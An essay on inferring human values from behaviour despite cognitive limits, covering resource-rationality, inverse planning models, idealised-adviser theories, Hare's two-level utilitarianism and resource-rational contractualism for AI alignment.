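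When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Any pair that fits Joe must contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, and the three strange readings in the table need little more. The first just describes what he does, attaches a reward of 1 to it and has him take the highest reward. The sensible reading must also contain the value of each food and the size of his bias, so a preference for simplicity favours the strange readings.

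It also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. We can take the sensible reading, reverse all its rewards, and have the planner reverse them back before it uses them. This adds only two short instructions to the program and leaves Joe's behaviour unchanged, but on this reading he dislikes everything he seemed to like.

The reversal argument is a proof, as long as the programming language can express such simple steps briefly, but the claim that every sensible reading is much longer than the strange ones is still a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the account would have to specify by how much. Someone might still find a short account of human bias, but its reversed version would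 be nearly as short.

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as choosing well and which goals are likely.

### What resource-rationality can rule out

One such assumption is that people make good use of limited computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for it by comparing it with two alternatives. We could give a computer a list of known biases, but the list might leave out important ones. We could also let it learn people's biases along with their preferences, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies if we don't restrict what those biases might be. Resource-rationality restricts them to errors that would make sense for someone with limited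 time and memory, which the paper suggests may avoid the problem.

In Joe's case, the resource-rational standard rules out some of the strange readings but not all. Finding the worst option takes as much work as finding the best, so no shortage of time or memory could make it sensible to aim for the worst. That rules out the second reading in the table. The third is harder to rule out. If effort is unpleasant in itself, an agent with no other goals wouldn't bother to walk to the cafeteria. But if effort matters only because the agent could have used it for something better, an agent with no goals loses nothing by going.

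We still can't rule out the first reading, because someone who wants whatever is at the front of the counter is choosing perfectly. To rule it out, we have to assume something about people's goals, such as that they rarely care where on the counter their food was.

We also still can't tell whether Joe prefers fruit or cake. We could give him more time, assuming the front item would then dominate his attention less. If he began to take the fruit wherever it was placed, we would have some evidence that he preferred it. But SuperReasoner has all the time he needs, and he may still take whatever is at the front.

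Suppose now that the foods stand side by side, and Joe takes the fruit 73% of the time. Many programs that learn preferences assume that the probability of choosing an option c follows the formula

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c)),

where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is very large she almost always chooses the best. With two options, a probability of 73% means that β times the difference in utility is 1. If we measure utility in dollars, several explanations fit:

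| β | How much more the fruit is worth to Joe |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 |
| 4 | $0.25 |
| −1 | −$1.00 |

His choices between the foods determine only the product of the two numbers. To separate them, we have to measure β in some other way. For instance, we could have him choose quickly between sums of money and see how often he takes the larger. If β were 4, we could infer that he values the fruit 25 cents more than the cake. This works only if he is as careful with food as with money, and if he prefers more money to less.

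*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises this formula because people's errors are systematic, not just random. A more realistic planner could describe Joe better, but it would have more parts to measure.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that resource-rationality can solve their problem in practice. They think we would have to find the ancestral environment in which human biases made sense, and assume that our goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The objection about ancestral environments is weaker against versions of resource-rationality that judge people by the environments they have actually experienced. We would still have to know what those environments were like and what goals people had in them.

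Even if we knew exactly how a person plans, her behaviour would leave some ambiguity about what she values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that behaviour reveals a reward function only up to a certain kind of adjustment. Roughly, if we add a bonus to the reward function whenever she enters a room and subtract it when she leaves, with a correction for the time in between, she will behave the same way in that environment.

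### Models that allow for mistakes

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers a person's preferences together with her false beliefs and her inconsistency over time. It represents the inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. A person who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her now. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

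In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch. The model can explain her behaviour by a high rate of random error or by her failure to foresee the temptation. If she didn't foresee it, the cafe must be worth more to her than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set off for it, but not so much more that she could resist them. Beth has similar preferences but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

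Evans and his co-authors then considered someone who went to a doughnut shop twice and to the cafe once, by the longer route. A model that allowed only for random errors inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Their model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% said she preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of seven points. This shows that people don't simply count choices, but 54% is too close to an even split to establish that most people would say she preferred the cafe.

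The experiment compares the model with human judgement because nobody can know what an imaginary person really prefers. Evans and colleagues decided in advance that the person's true preferences are those she has before discounting. Joe would probably agree with them when he is in front of the mirror, but he might not when he is in the cafeteria.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled people's limited ability to plan ahead. Their simulated agents explore a limited number of possibilities, act on the most promising partial plan, and then plan again. In a maze with locked doors, such an agent may use up a key to get closer to a gem and only later discover that it needed more keys to reach it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program can infer that the gem was the goal and that the agent planned badly, whereas a method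 that assumes goals are always achievable would infer a different goal.

Eight people watched ten runs through the maze, six of which included detours or failures, and judged the agent's goal. The program's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method that treats detours as random slips. The program also identified the goals of five real people fairly well. After three-quarters of their actions, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a word-building task with five.

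But the program's accuracy can depend heavily on its assumptions about the planner. In the word-building task, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the simulated agents used a cruder method of judging their progress than the program assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this partly to such agents behaving more randomly, which makes any goal harder to infer. The researchers also gave the program a short list of possible goals, which did not include avoiding the gems.

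Recent models include other limits. *More Than Irrational* (2025) deals with limited memory, which earlier models of this kind had mostly neglected. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), Kim, Jeong and colleagues let the number of steps a person looks ahead vary with the situation. Their model learns a single reward and several planners that look different distances ahead, then estimates how much each planner contributes in each situation.

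The researchers used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. On episodes held out of the training data, their model correctly predicted the next action 64.7% of the time in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for a standard method. In the overtaking task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

Better predictions don't show that the inferred reward is correct, since all the readings of Joe predict his behaviour perfectly. Kim and colleagues found that the reward they inferred was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the better predictions seem to come mostly from a better account of how people plan. Measures based on how far ahead people seemed to look also correlated with questionnaire answers, one with anxiety and another with impulsive action. These correlations are separate evidence that the model has picked up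 something real about these people, but the questionnaires don't measure foresight directly.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the goal as known and estimates what a driver is paying attention to. If she passes very close to a parked car, she may not have noticed it. If we assumed that her attention was unlimited, we could still explain her driving by supposing that she doesn't mind getting close. But if we assume that she wants to keep her distance, the manoeuvre is evidence about her attention. The paper applies the method to computer-controlled drivers in scenarios taken from real traffic, so we don't yet know how well it works on people.

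### Knowing the limits separately

When we use people's choices to estimate their cognitive limits, we have to assume something about their goals, and vice versa. So resource-rationality can help us infer values only if we have separate evidence about those limits. One source is a task with a known goal, such as a game with prizes, though even there we assume that the participants want to win. That assumption is usually safe, but it doesn't come from their behaviour alone.

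The assumption also involves a view about which choices should count as a person's own. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends resource-rationality partly because it gives more weight to decisions people make after thinking for longer. Few would object to this for someone choosing a pension, but Joe thinks there is a place for spontaneity, and he might not want his choices in front of the mirror to count for more just because he thought about them for longer.

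Even complete knowledge of a person's limits may not be enough to infer her values. We know exactly how the person with the job offers compares two jobs. She counts attributes without considering how much each one matters to her, so her choices fit any weights, as long as she wants more of each attribute.

If we also assume that counting makes the best use of her limited time, we can exclude weights so unequal that she would do better to look at only one attribute. The remaining weights could still include some that slightly favour pay, which put job A first, and some that slightly favour interest, which put job C first.

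## Whether bounded standards defeat the restatement of human values

Suppose someone worked out a utility function for the person with the three job offers by asking what she would prefer if she could think without limits, and the function ranked job A first. She might answer that she will never be able to think that way, so the preferences of someone who could are no concern of hers.

### The argument from limits

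We can set out her answer as an argument with three premises:

1. The correct standard for judging an agent takes its limits into account.
2. To restate a person's values as the utility function of an unbounded agent is to judge them by a standard that ignores her limits.
3. If someone arrives at a set of values by judging a person by the wrong standard, those values have no authority over her, meaning that she makes no mistake by ignoring them.

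It follows that the restated values have no authority over the person they came from.

The first premise is attractive because ideal rationality demands that people check all their beliefs and preferences for contradictions, and nobody has time to do that. Defenders of ideal rationality often compare it to models in physics that leave out friction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* points out that physicists add the friction later and regard the result as an improvement, while philosophers often treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final. The same complaint applies to restatement if nobody adds the person's limits back in.

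But the first premise is about how to judge the way a person thinks and chooses. Whether or not there is a separate ideal kind of rationality, this premise doesn't determine what she should want. For example, the size of her working memory can't settle whether pay matters more than a short commute. The argument reaches a conclusion about her values only by relying on the second premise, which treats restating them as a way of judging them.

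People can restate someone's values without criticising that person. A solicitor who turns a client's rambling wishes into a will isn't accusing him of irrationality. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a similar purpose in a comment on a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author. A chess programmer can't do much with the instruction to make good moves, but once she has a precise definition of winning, she knows what perfect play would be and can write a program that approximates it. Yudkowsky wants a definition of what people value for the same reason. The unbounded agent then defines a target without anyone having to behave like it.

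The second premise is still partly right. If the client has left the same house to two people, the solicitor can't carry out both gifts. Similarly, restating cyclic preferences requires dropping or reversing one of them, which means treating it as a mistake.

The third premise is false as it stands. A shopper who can't add up forty prices in her head still owes the correct total, because the prices determine it. A standard she can't meet can therefore give an answer that binds her, as long as things she already accepts determine that answer. In the case of the three jobs, the person's attitudes don't determine a ranking. Someone with unlimited time and memory would have the same problem if her motives didn't determine the weights.

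### Bounded standards also need ends

A defender of restatement can also turn the argument against bounded standards, because we can't use the formula V = U − C to say which method of choosing is best until someone supplies U. Icard accepts this and treats every verdict about the best an agent can do as conditional on her limits and on what it means for things to go well for her.

Suppose the person compares the jobs in a random order by counting attributes. She is equally likely to end up with each job, so her average score is 2 whatever the weights are. She could instead spend an evening working out the weights and then take the best job, but the evening would lower her score by 0.1. If the weights are equal, every job scores 2 and she has wasted her evening. If one attribute has half the weight and the others have a quarter each, the best job scores 2.25, or 2.15 after the evening is subtracted,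 so counting is the worse method. We can't say whether counting was resource-rational until we know something about the weights.

We don't need to know everything about them, though. In this example, it makes no difference which attribute gets the extra weight. We also only need to value the outcomes of this decision, whereas an unbounded agent may have to rank every possible future. To judge someone who satisfices, we only need to count an acceptable outcome as 1 and any other as 0. The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt joked that this was constrained maximisation with "only constraints and no maximization". Bounded standards can therefore work with much less than a full utility function, but someone still has to say which outcomes are acceptable.

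The formula also requires us to measure outcomes and the time and effort spent thinking on one scale. Icard mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for an ailing parent and joining the French Resistance. If nothing makes these options comparable, we can't calculate how many hours he should spend thinking about the choice. Icard also cites Elijah Millgram, who argues that it would be irrational to have overall preferences that a utility function could represent. If Millgram is right, this is a problem for restatement and for resource-rational judgements about a whole life.

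Icard lists five places the utilities could come from, and they differ in whether anyone has to restate a person's values:

- Stipulation. The researchers who asked people to predict when a man would board a bus decided how many points each error cost. They didn't have to restate anybody's values, but only because the participants had agreed to play for points.
- Evolutionary fitness. A biologist can count offspring without asking anyone what she wants. But a woman who decides not to have children hasn't made a mistake about her own values.
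- Pleasure. If we could measure all pleasures on one scale, as the economist Francis Edgeworth believed, we could add them up. A person who also cares about honesty would find that we had replaced her values rather than restated them.
- Revealed preference. This starts from the person's own choices. If they form a cycle, no utility function fits them, so someone has to restate them first.
- Objective goodness. If some things are good whatever anyone thinks, we could judge the jobs by how much good each would do. But Icard notes that this may depend partly on what the person prefers, in which case we may still have to work out what that is.

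Even judging behavior by fitness requires choosing what to measure. Icard describes an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A bird can lay ten eggs in one nest or five in each of two, and each nest has a 10% chance of escaping predators. On average, one egg survives either way, but the chance of losing every egg is 90% with one nest and 81% with two. A biologist who looks only at the average will call the strategies equally good, while one who cares about the survival of the bird's line will prefer two nests.

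To judge a person by her own ends, we would most naturally look to her preferences, and those are what need restating. This reply is strong against anyone who rejects restatement but thinks that the person can use resource-rationality to decide how to choose a job. It doesn't show that restatement will succeed. If nobody can find the missing weights, the bounded standard can compare her methods only where the result doesn't depend on those weights.

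### Predictions have answers

Ecological rationality has a similar gap, because researchers can score a heuristic's accuracy only on questions that have right answers, such as who won a football match. Suppose the person with the job offers tries to use take-the-best anyway. She has held five jobs, which she can compare in ten pairs. For each attribute, she works out how often the job that scored higher on it also turned out better, using two different measures of how good a job was.

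| Attribute | Higher-scoring job was more satisfying | Higher-scoring job left her with more savings |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Interest | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Closeness to home | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If she wants to predict satisfaction, she should look at closeness first, and take-the-best picks job B. If she wants to predict savings, she should look at pay first, and take-the-best picks job A. Her records show how satisfied she was and how much she saved, but not whether she should choose between the new offers by satisfaction or by savings.

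Satisfaction alone is too narrow a criterion for judging choices. Someone who takes a dull job to support her brother hasn't chosen badly just because she would enjoy another job more. We could add his welfare to the criterion, but we would then need to know how much it should count.

### Values that depend on limits

Another form of the argument from limits is that some of what people value may exist only because they are limited, so an agent without limits would have no use for it. Plans may be an example, because people who have made a plan often treat the question as settled.

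In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman gives two reasons for making plans instead of deciding everything when the time comes. Thinking takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also have to coordinate their activities with one another and with what they will do later. Plans serve these purposes only if people don't keep reconsidering them.

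In one of Bratman's examples, a person has decided to go to the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected. He may be right to go in anyway, even if he would have changed his mind had he stopped to think. Suppose that reconsidering takes 2 units of effort, and that one time in ten it leads to an evening worth 10 units more. The average gain is 1 unit, which is less than the effort, so he does better with a habit of sticking to his plans. An unbounded agent could reconsider without effort and would gain 1 unit on average.

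The unbounded agent loses nothing of value here, because the person wanted a good evening and avoided reconsidering only to save effort. In his paper, Bratman assumes that practical rationality is ultimately about satisfying rational desires, so he justifies stable plans by their results. According to Icard, philosophers widely agree that planning is a means to other ends, but Bratman argued in 2018 that stable intentions also help people govern themselves over time, which he considers valuable in itself.

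Some reasons for keeping to a plan would still apply if thinking took no time or effort. *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* considers "frictionless deliberators", who are limited only in what they can carry out. Such an agent still couldn't write a whole book at once, so it would need an intention that covered months of work. It would also have reason to keep to a lunch plan, because its friends would want to know whether it was coming.

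Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle gives a stranger reason. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill but do no lasting harm. By the afternoon, you will know whether you have the money, and drinking can't change that. If you foresee that you will refuse to drink, you can't form the intention and you don't get the money, however fast you think. Edward McClennen argues that you should become the kind of person who sticks to such a plan and drinks. Bratman disagrees, because by the afternoon it will be obvious that you would do better not to drink.

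Keeping a promise without recalculating is a better example for opponents of restatement, although Bratman's theory doesn't support it. He discusses J. J. C. Smart's charge of "superstitious rule-worship" against people who justify a rule by its good consequences but still follow it when they can see that breaking it would be better, as with a promise to someone dying on a desert island. To avoid a similar charge, Bratman says that a person should reconsider a plan when she would obviously gain by doing so, unless she has reason to distrust her judgement.

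But someone may value being a friend who doesn't check every morning whether her promises are still worth keeping. An unbounded agent could keep its promises regardless, but it can't be that friend, because it already knows whether they are worth keeping.

Loyalty can depend on limits in a different way. If a person has three free evenings a month and spends one helping a friend move house, she gives up something that matters to her. An agent with unlimited time could help everyone without giving anything up.

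We can sort these cases by asking what happens when we remove the limit.

| Case | What the person could do without the limit | What happens to what she values |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaying an energy supplier for the same product | Compare every price | She gets what she wanted for less |
| Keeping to a plan to save effort | Reconsider for free | She no longer needs the habit |
| Keeping a promise without asking if it is still worth it | Know the answer at once | She can't keep the promise in this way |
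| Giving a friend a scarce evening | Give everyone an evening | She gives nothing up |

In the first case, the limit only hid what the person wanted, but in the cases of the promise and the evening, removing the limit changes what she can have. We could tell the two kinds of case apart by asking whether she would see the change as getting what she was after or as losing something. Her answer may depend on when we ask, since someone who no longer had any limits might not miss what she had lost.

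A utility function can still represent values that depend on human limits, such as keeping a promise without recalculating whether to. An unbounded agent could assign high utility to a world in which limited people keep promises this way, even though it couldn't do so itself. But we can't find that function simply by asking what a person would want for herself if she had no limits.

### Advice from an idealised self

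Philosophers who explain a person's good by what an idealised version of her would want have faced the same problem. In an example from crazy88's post, a person who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows the start time, so it has no desire to look it up.

The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this by having the idealised self give advice. Adler (2016) quotes his account in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*. We start with an actual person, A, and create an idealised version, A+, by giving him unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about himself and his circumstances. We then ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual situation. A+ can therefore recommend looking up the film, or keeping a promise without recalculating, even if A+ would have no use for either.

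A's limits may also restrict what A+, her fully informed self, can sensibly recommend. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that A+ can't want A to want something that it would be irrational for A to want. We also have to explain how A could rationally come to want it, so the recommendation depends on what A+ could reliably tell her. If A+ could only tell her to take job B, and she had no reason to trust the message, it might not be reasonable for her to want job B. On this view, even an ideal account has to consider how much a limited person can understand.

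David Sobel raised four objections to such accounts in 1994, which crazy88 and the co-author summarise:

- A person's outlook changes, so she has a different idealised self at each time, and they may disagree.
- She may have to live some lives to judge them, and living one may bias her view of the next. The idealised self would then have to live each life, forget it, and remember them all at the end. But remembering a life may be too different from living it.
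- This process might drive the idealised self mad.
- The idealised self might see her actual life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and decide that she would be better off dead.

The last objection comes closest to the argument from limits, because the adviser finds a life poor only by comparing it with an unlimited one. The two objections about forgetting arise because the adviser still has a human memory. We could remove that limit too, but it would then be less clear that the adviser's reactions showed what those lives would be like for the person it advises.

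Like SuperReasoner in the cafeteria, an adviser with full information would still need a way to get from the facts to a recommendation. The person's present views about how to reflect could supply one, but those views may conflict too, and she could not be wrong about them. Using the views she would have after reflecting makes the account circular, because many ways of reflecting produce someone who approves of them. For example, a person who spends a year reading only economists may conclude that this was the best way to reflect.

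In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea for AI called coherent extrapolated volition, which would build AI around what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. crazy88 and a co-author argue that it can survive some of Sobel's objections because it is a way of finding out what people value, not a definition of value, so it only has to be accurate enough. Dale Dorsey likewise argues that critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ. But if an idealised self's advice is only evidence of what is good for a person, we still need a separate account of what is good for them.

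To deal with disagreement, crazy88 and the co-author consider a parliament, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Simulated versions of a person who have developed from different starting points would vote and trade. The two writers think this avoids all of Sobel's objections except the last.

The parliament doesn't help much with the three jobs. Suppose it has three members. The first gives half the weight to pay, the second to interest and the third to closeness, and each divides the rest equally between the other two criteria. The first ranks the jobs A, B, C; the second C, A, B; and the third B, C, A. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces the cycle she started with. If they add up their scores instead, the jobs tie at 6 each. The members could trade votes if each cared more about some decisions than others, but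 someone would have to say how to compare the strength of their preferences.

Adler studies a related problem, in which several idealised advisers disagree about what is morally better. He wants a rule that treats the advisers equally, respects their agreement, and ranks any two options only by their views of those two. If there are more than two options and the advisers can disagree in any way, only a unanimity rule meets these conditions. Applied to the three members, this rule ranks no job above another. It would still be useful for ruling out a fourth job that was worse than A on pay, interest and distance, since every member would reject it.

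### Norms for how to reflect

One of Wei Dai's alternatives is a relativist view, on which there are facts about how a person should turn her motives into preferences. Bounded standards seem able to provide some of these facts, because they are about how to think with limited time. For example, they could include considering her reasons in more than one order and not deciding when she is tired, so that her answer depends less on accidents such as whether she has had coffee.

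This advice reduces variance, which she can measure by thinking the choice through on ten evenings. She would have to know the right answer to measure bias. If she always takes the best-paid job, she will get the same answer on all ten evenings, just as she always gets the same estimate by assuming that a commute takes 35 minutes. She can time the commute to see whether 35 minutes is close, but she has no similar check on her choice of job.

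The rule for when to stop thinking has the same problem. Under this rule, she should continue while the expected improvement in her choice outweighs the time and effort of more thinking, but here she is trying to decide what would count as an improvement.

Bounded standards are more useful on Dai's subjectivist view, where a person's real values are whatever she would reliably settle on after enough reflection, because this gives her an answer to aim at. If a month of thought would always lead her to put closeness first, and a single evening would do so eight times in ten, we can ask whether the added reliability is worth the extra time. On the relativist view, *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* allows that even the answer she would always reach could be wrong, and no effort-saving method could reveal this. If her reflection never settles, as on the moral anti-realist view, there is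 no fixed answer for an evening's thought to approximate.

*Rational Planning Agency* (2017) asks whether a planning agent would still accept the norms of planning after reflecting on them. We could apply the same test to norms of reflection. A person who learned that she always agreed with whichever friend she had spoken to last would probably stop trusting her conclusions. The test excludes some bad methods, but it would not exclude the method used by the person who read only economists.

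### Restating the choice among three jobs

Suppose that every way of reflecting leads the person with the three offers to give half the weight to closeness and a quarter each to pay and interest. Job B then comes first and job A last, so her preference for A over B was a mistake, and she has a reason to correct it. Her limits only kept her from finding this ranking, so they give her no reason to reject it.

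Suppose closeness matters to her because she wants to spend her evenings with her father, and a long journey would use up the time. An idealised version of her with unlimited time wouldn't mind the journey. If it weighted pay and interest equally, job A would score 2.5, job C 2 and job B 1.5, so job B, which is best for her, would come last. To avoid this, we have to ask what the idealised version would want for someone who has only a few hours each evening.

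If she settles on different weights each time she reflects, neither an ideal nor a bounded standard can determine which job she should take, and she will have to choose without one. Once she has accepted job B and arranged her week around it, reconsidering has drawbacks it didn't have before. Bratman's reasons for sticking to a plan then apply to her, even though nothing made B the right choice to begin with.

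## Moral rules as low-cost substitutes for ideal agreement

Moral rules can save effort. A person who routinely keeps her promises doesn't have to work out each time whether everyone would be better off if she broke one. Some philosophers and psychologists think that many moral rules exist for this reason, as substitutes for calculations or negotiations that nobody has time to carry out.

This view makes sense only if we distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how someone should choose. A utilitarian can think that the right act is the one that does the most good, and also that people do more good by following a few rules than by calculating the effects of everything they do. Thorstad's level separation is similar, since we judge the hotel room a woman books separately from how she chose it.

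### Hare's archangel and prole

The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) discusses situations in which a person's duties seem to conflict. Suppose the woman who took job B has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and that morning her father falls ill. At the intuitive level, she relies on principles she learned growing up, such as keeping promises and looking after her parents. Here those principles conflict, so she has to move to the critical level and consider everyone's preferences impartially. People also think at the critical level when deciding which principles to live by.

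*R.M. Hare*, an Oxford web page on Hare's work, describes the two imaginary characters he used to illustrate the two levels. The archangel thinks only critically and doesn't favour himself, his family or his friends. The "prole" thinks only intuitively and has every human weakness to an extreme degree. Real people need both kinds of thinking but aren't very good at the critical kind. The archangel is in effect an unbounded, impartial agent, and his choices show what the criterion requires.

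According to the article *Two-level utilitarianism*, Hare thought critical thinking was necessary when principles conflict and when a case is so unusual that they may not fit it. But people can easily persuade themselves that their own case is unusual. Suppose a person makes 100 promises and ought to break five of them. If she looks for exceptions, she recognises 70% of the real ones but also wrongly sees an exception in 10% of the other cases. On average, she will make 11 mistakes, keeping 1.5 promises she should have broken and breaking 9.5 she should have kept. If she always keeps her promises, she will make only five mistakes.

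This favours the simple rule as long as all mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly keeping a promise is ten times as bad as wrongly breaking one, always keeping them does 50 units of harm and looking for exceptions does 24.5. She should therefore think critically when wrongly following the rule would do serious harm.

Critics also object that people who regard their principles as mere guidelines will be less committed to them. If so, a person might do better by Hare's own criterion if she didn't believe his theory.

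### Heuristics without an ideal

Gigerenzer (2010) keeps the simple rules but doesn't use the archangel as a standard. In his account, moral satisficing, people's moral behaviour comes from social heuristics and the environments in which they use them. These heuristics aren't good or bad in themselves. For example, someone who does what most of her colleagues do will submit honest expenses if most of them do, and false ones if most of them cheat. A manager who wants honest expenses may achieve more by changing the office environment than by improving employees' character.

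But we need another standard to say that honest expense claims are better. Gigerenzer (2008), in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?*, accepts that heuristics are "explanations of actual behavior; they are not normative ideals". The manager doesn't need a complete moral theory to prefer honesty to fraud. Moral satisficing helps less when people disagree about which result is better, such as whether to give a bonus to the most productive worker or the one who needs it most.

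### What everyone would agree to

Contractualists think that right conduct depends on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, uses this idea to explain how people make moral judgements. In their ideal, everyone affected by a decision negotiates over that particular case. This usually takes too much time and effort, so people imagine the negotiation or reuse an earlier result, and they settle on general terms that cover many cases. The table combines these two ways of saving effort.

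| | Terms for this case | How much each person's welfare counts | A rule about what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual negotiation | Two parents discuss who will collect the children today | A public health agency decides how to divide limited resources | A legislature debates a law |
| Imagined negotiation | "Would she let me take this snack if I could ask her?" | "Would he feel that I value him enough?" | "What if everybody did that?" |
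| Earlier result | A teacher treats a late student as she did last time | Parents divide desserts equally, as they usually do | A customer waits in line |

Levine and colleagues call imagined negotiation over a single case "virtual bargaining". Universalisation, the question "What if everybody did that?", is an imagined negotiation over a rule. Following an existing rule usually takes the least effort, because the person doesn't have to imagine a negotiation or the consequences of her act.

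A rule saves little effort if it is too specific and leads to too many mistakes if it is too general. Levine and colleagues' examples are a rule against stealing from one particular woman in a cafe on 7 May and a rule against doing anything at all. A useful rule covers enough cases to make up for the mistakes it causes.

Hare also thought of moral rules as shortcuts, but he wanted them to approximate the greatest overall satisfaction of preferences, whereas contractualists want them to approximate an agreement that benefits everyone.

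### Two people and ten tokens

Levine and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who have to divide ten tokens. Each token is worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first has no reason to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, instead maximises the product of their gains. Each person therefore gets five tokens, which makes the product 5 × 10 = 50, while a split of four and six in either direction makes it 48.

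Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, turn this into a standard for choosing how to make a moral decision. Strategy selection by cost works here much as it does in other resource-rational models. An agent should choose the mechanism m that achieves

max over m in M of 𝔼[ Δu₁(x_m) × Δu₂(x_m) × … × Δu_N(x_m) − C(m, x_m) ].

The symbols have these meanings:

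- M is the set of available mechanisms, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation.
- x_m is the arrangement that mechanism m leads to.
- Δu_i(x_m) is how much person i gains from it, compared with what she would have had without cooperation.
- C(m, x_m) is the cost of using the mechanism, including computation, storing a rule and asking people for information.
- 𝔼 is the expected value, since the agent may not know what other people want.

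Suppose the tokens are for a canteen and expire tonight. The first person has to divide them, and the second may be leaving early, in which case she can use only two. If she does leave early and he has given her five, he gains $5 and she gains $4, a product of 20. If he has given her two and kept eight, he gains $8 and she still gains $4, a product of 32. Splitting the tokens equally takes him $1 worth of effort, while calling her to negotiate takes $6 worth.

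| Chance that she can use only two | Net value of splitting equally | Net value of negotiating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 42.2 |
| 80% | 25 | 29.6 |

In the first row, for example, the expected product from an equal split is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47, and subtracting the effort leaves 46. He should use the rule when she is probably staying and ring her when she is probably leaving.

However, these verdicts depend on the unit of measurement, because the product of the two gains is in squared dollars while the effort is in dollars. If we measure everything in ten-cent units, the product becomes 100 times as large but the effort only ten times as large. The first row then becomes 4,690 for splitting equally and 4,760 for negotiating, so he should ring her after all. Taking the square root of the product would avoid this, but splitting equally would then win in both rows. Levine and colleagues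 describe their formula as only one way to formalise the idea, and this example suggests that the choice of formula matters a lot.

### How people judge broken rules

Several experiments suggest that people's judgements depend on more than rules and total welfare. In a 2020 study of universalisation by Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and others, participants judged a man who used a powerful new fishing hook. One person using it would do no harm, but the fish would die out if many people did. Participants were less likely to accept his behaviour when many others also wanted to use the hook, even though he was the only one who used it. His act had the same effects in both cases, so those effects can't explain the difference.

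Another experiment concerned a rule that the person it protects might agree to waive. Participants considered a hypothetical case in which someone can earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour can't be reached. Levine and colleagues report that virtual bargaining explained participants' judgements better than rules or welfare did. Participants thought painting the house was acceptable if the neighbour received a large enough share of the money.

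The neighbour's share makes this a good test because a rule against damaging other people's property forbids painting the house however much he receives, and moving money between the two people leaves the total about the same. But participants could have reached these answers without simulating a negotiation, by thinking that someone whose house changes colour deserves compensation.

If people choose between mechanisms resource-rationally, they should think harder when more is at stake. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource rational moral judgment*, varied the stakes in two moral dilemmas and found that when the stakes were higher, people more often used an effortful method instead of following a general rule. They found mixed evidence for the same pattern in language models.

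In life-and-death dilemmas, though, people often stick to rules, perhaps because this makes them seem trustworthy. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) likewise argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process people use.

### A test on language models

The 2025 paper on AI tests whether language models can make the same trade-off. Levine and colleagues used four models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. They wrote 120 easy and 120 hard cases in which an AI agent could break a rule, with the help of Gemini 2.5 Flash. (They had developed the prompts on a separate set of 130 cases, whose stories resembled those in Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*.)

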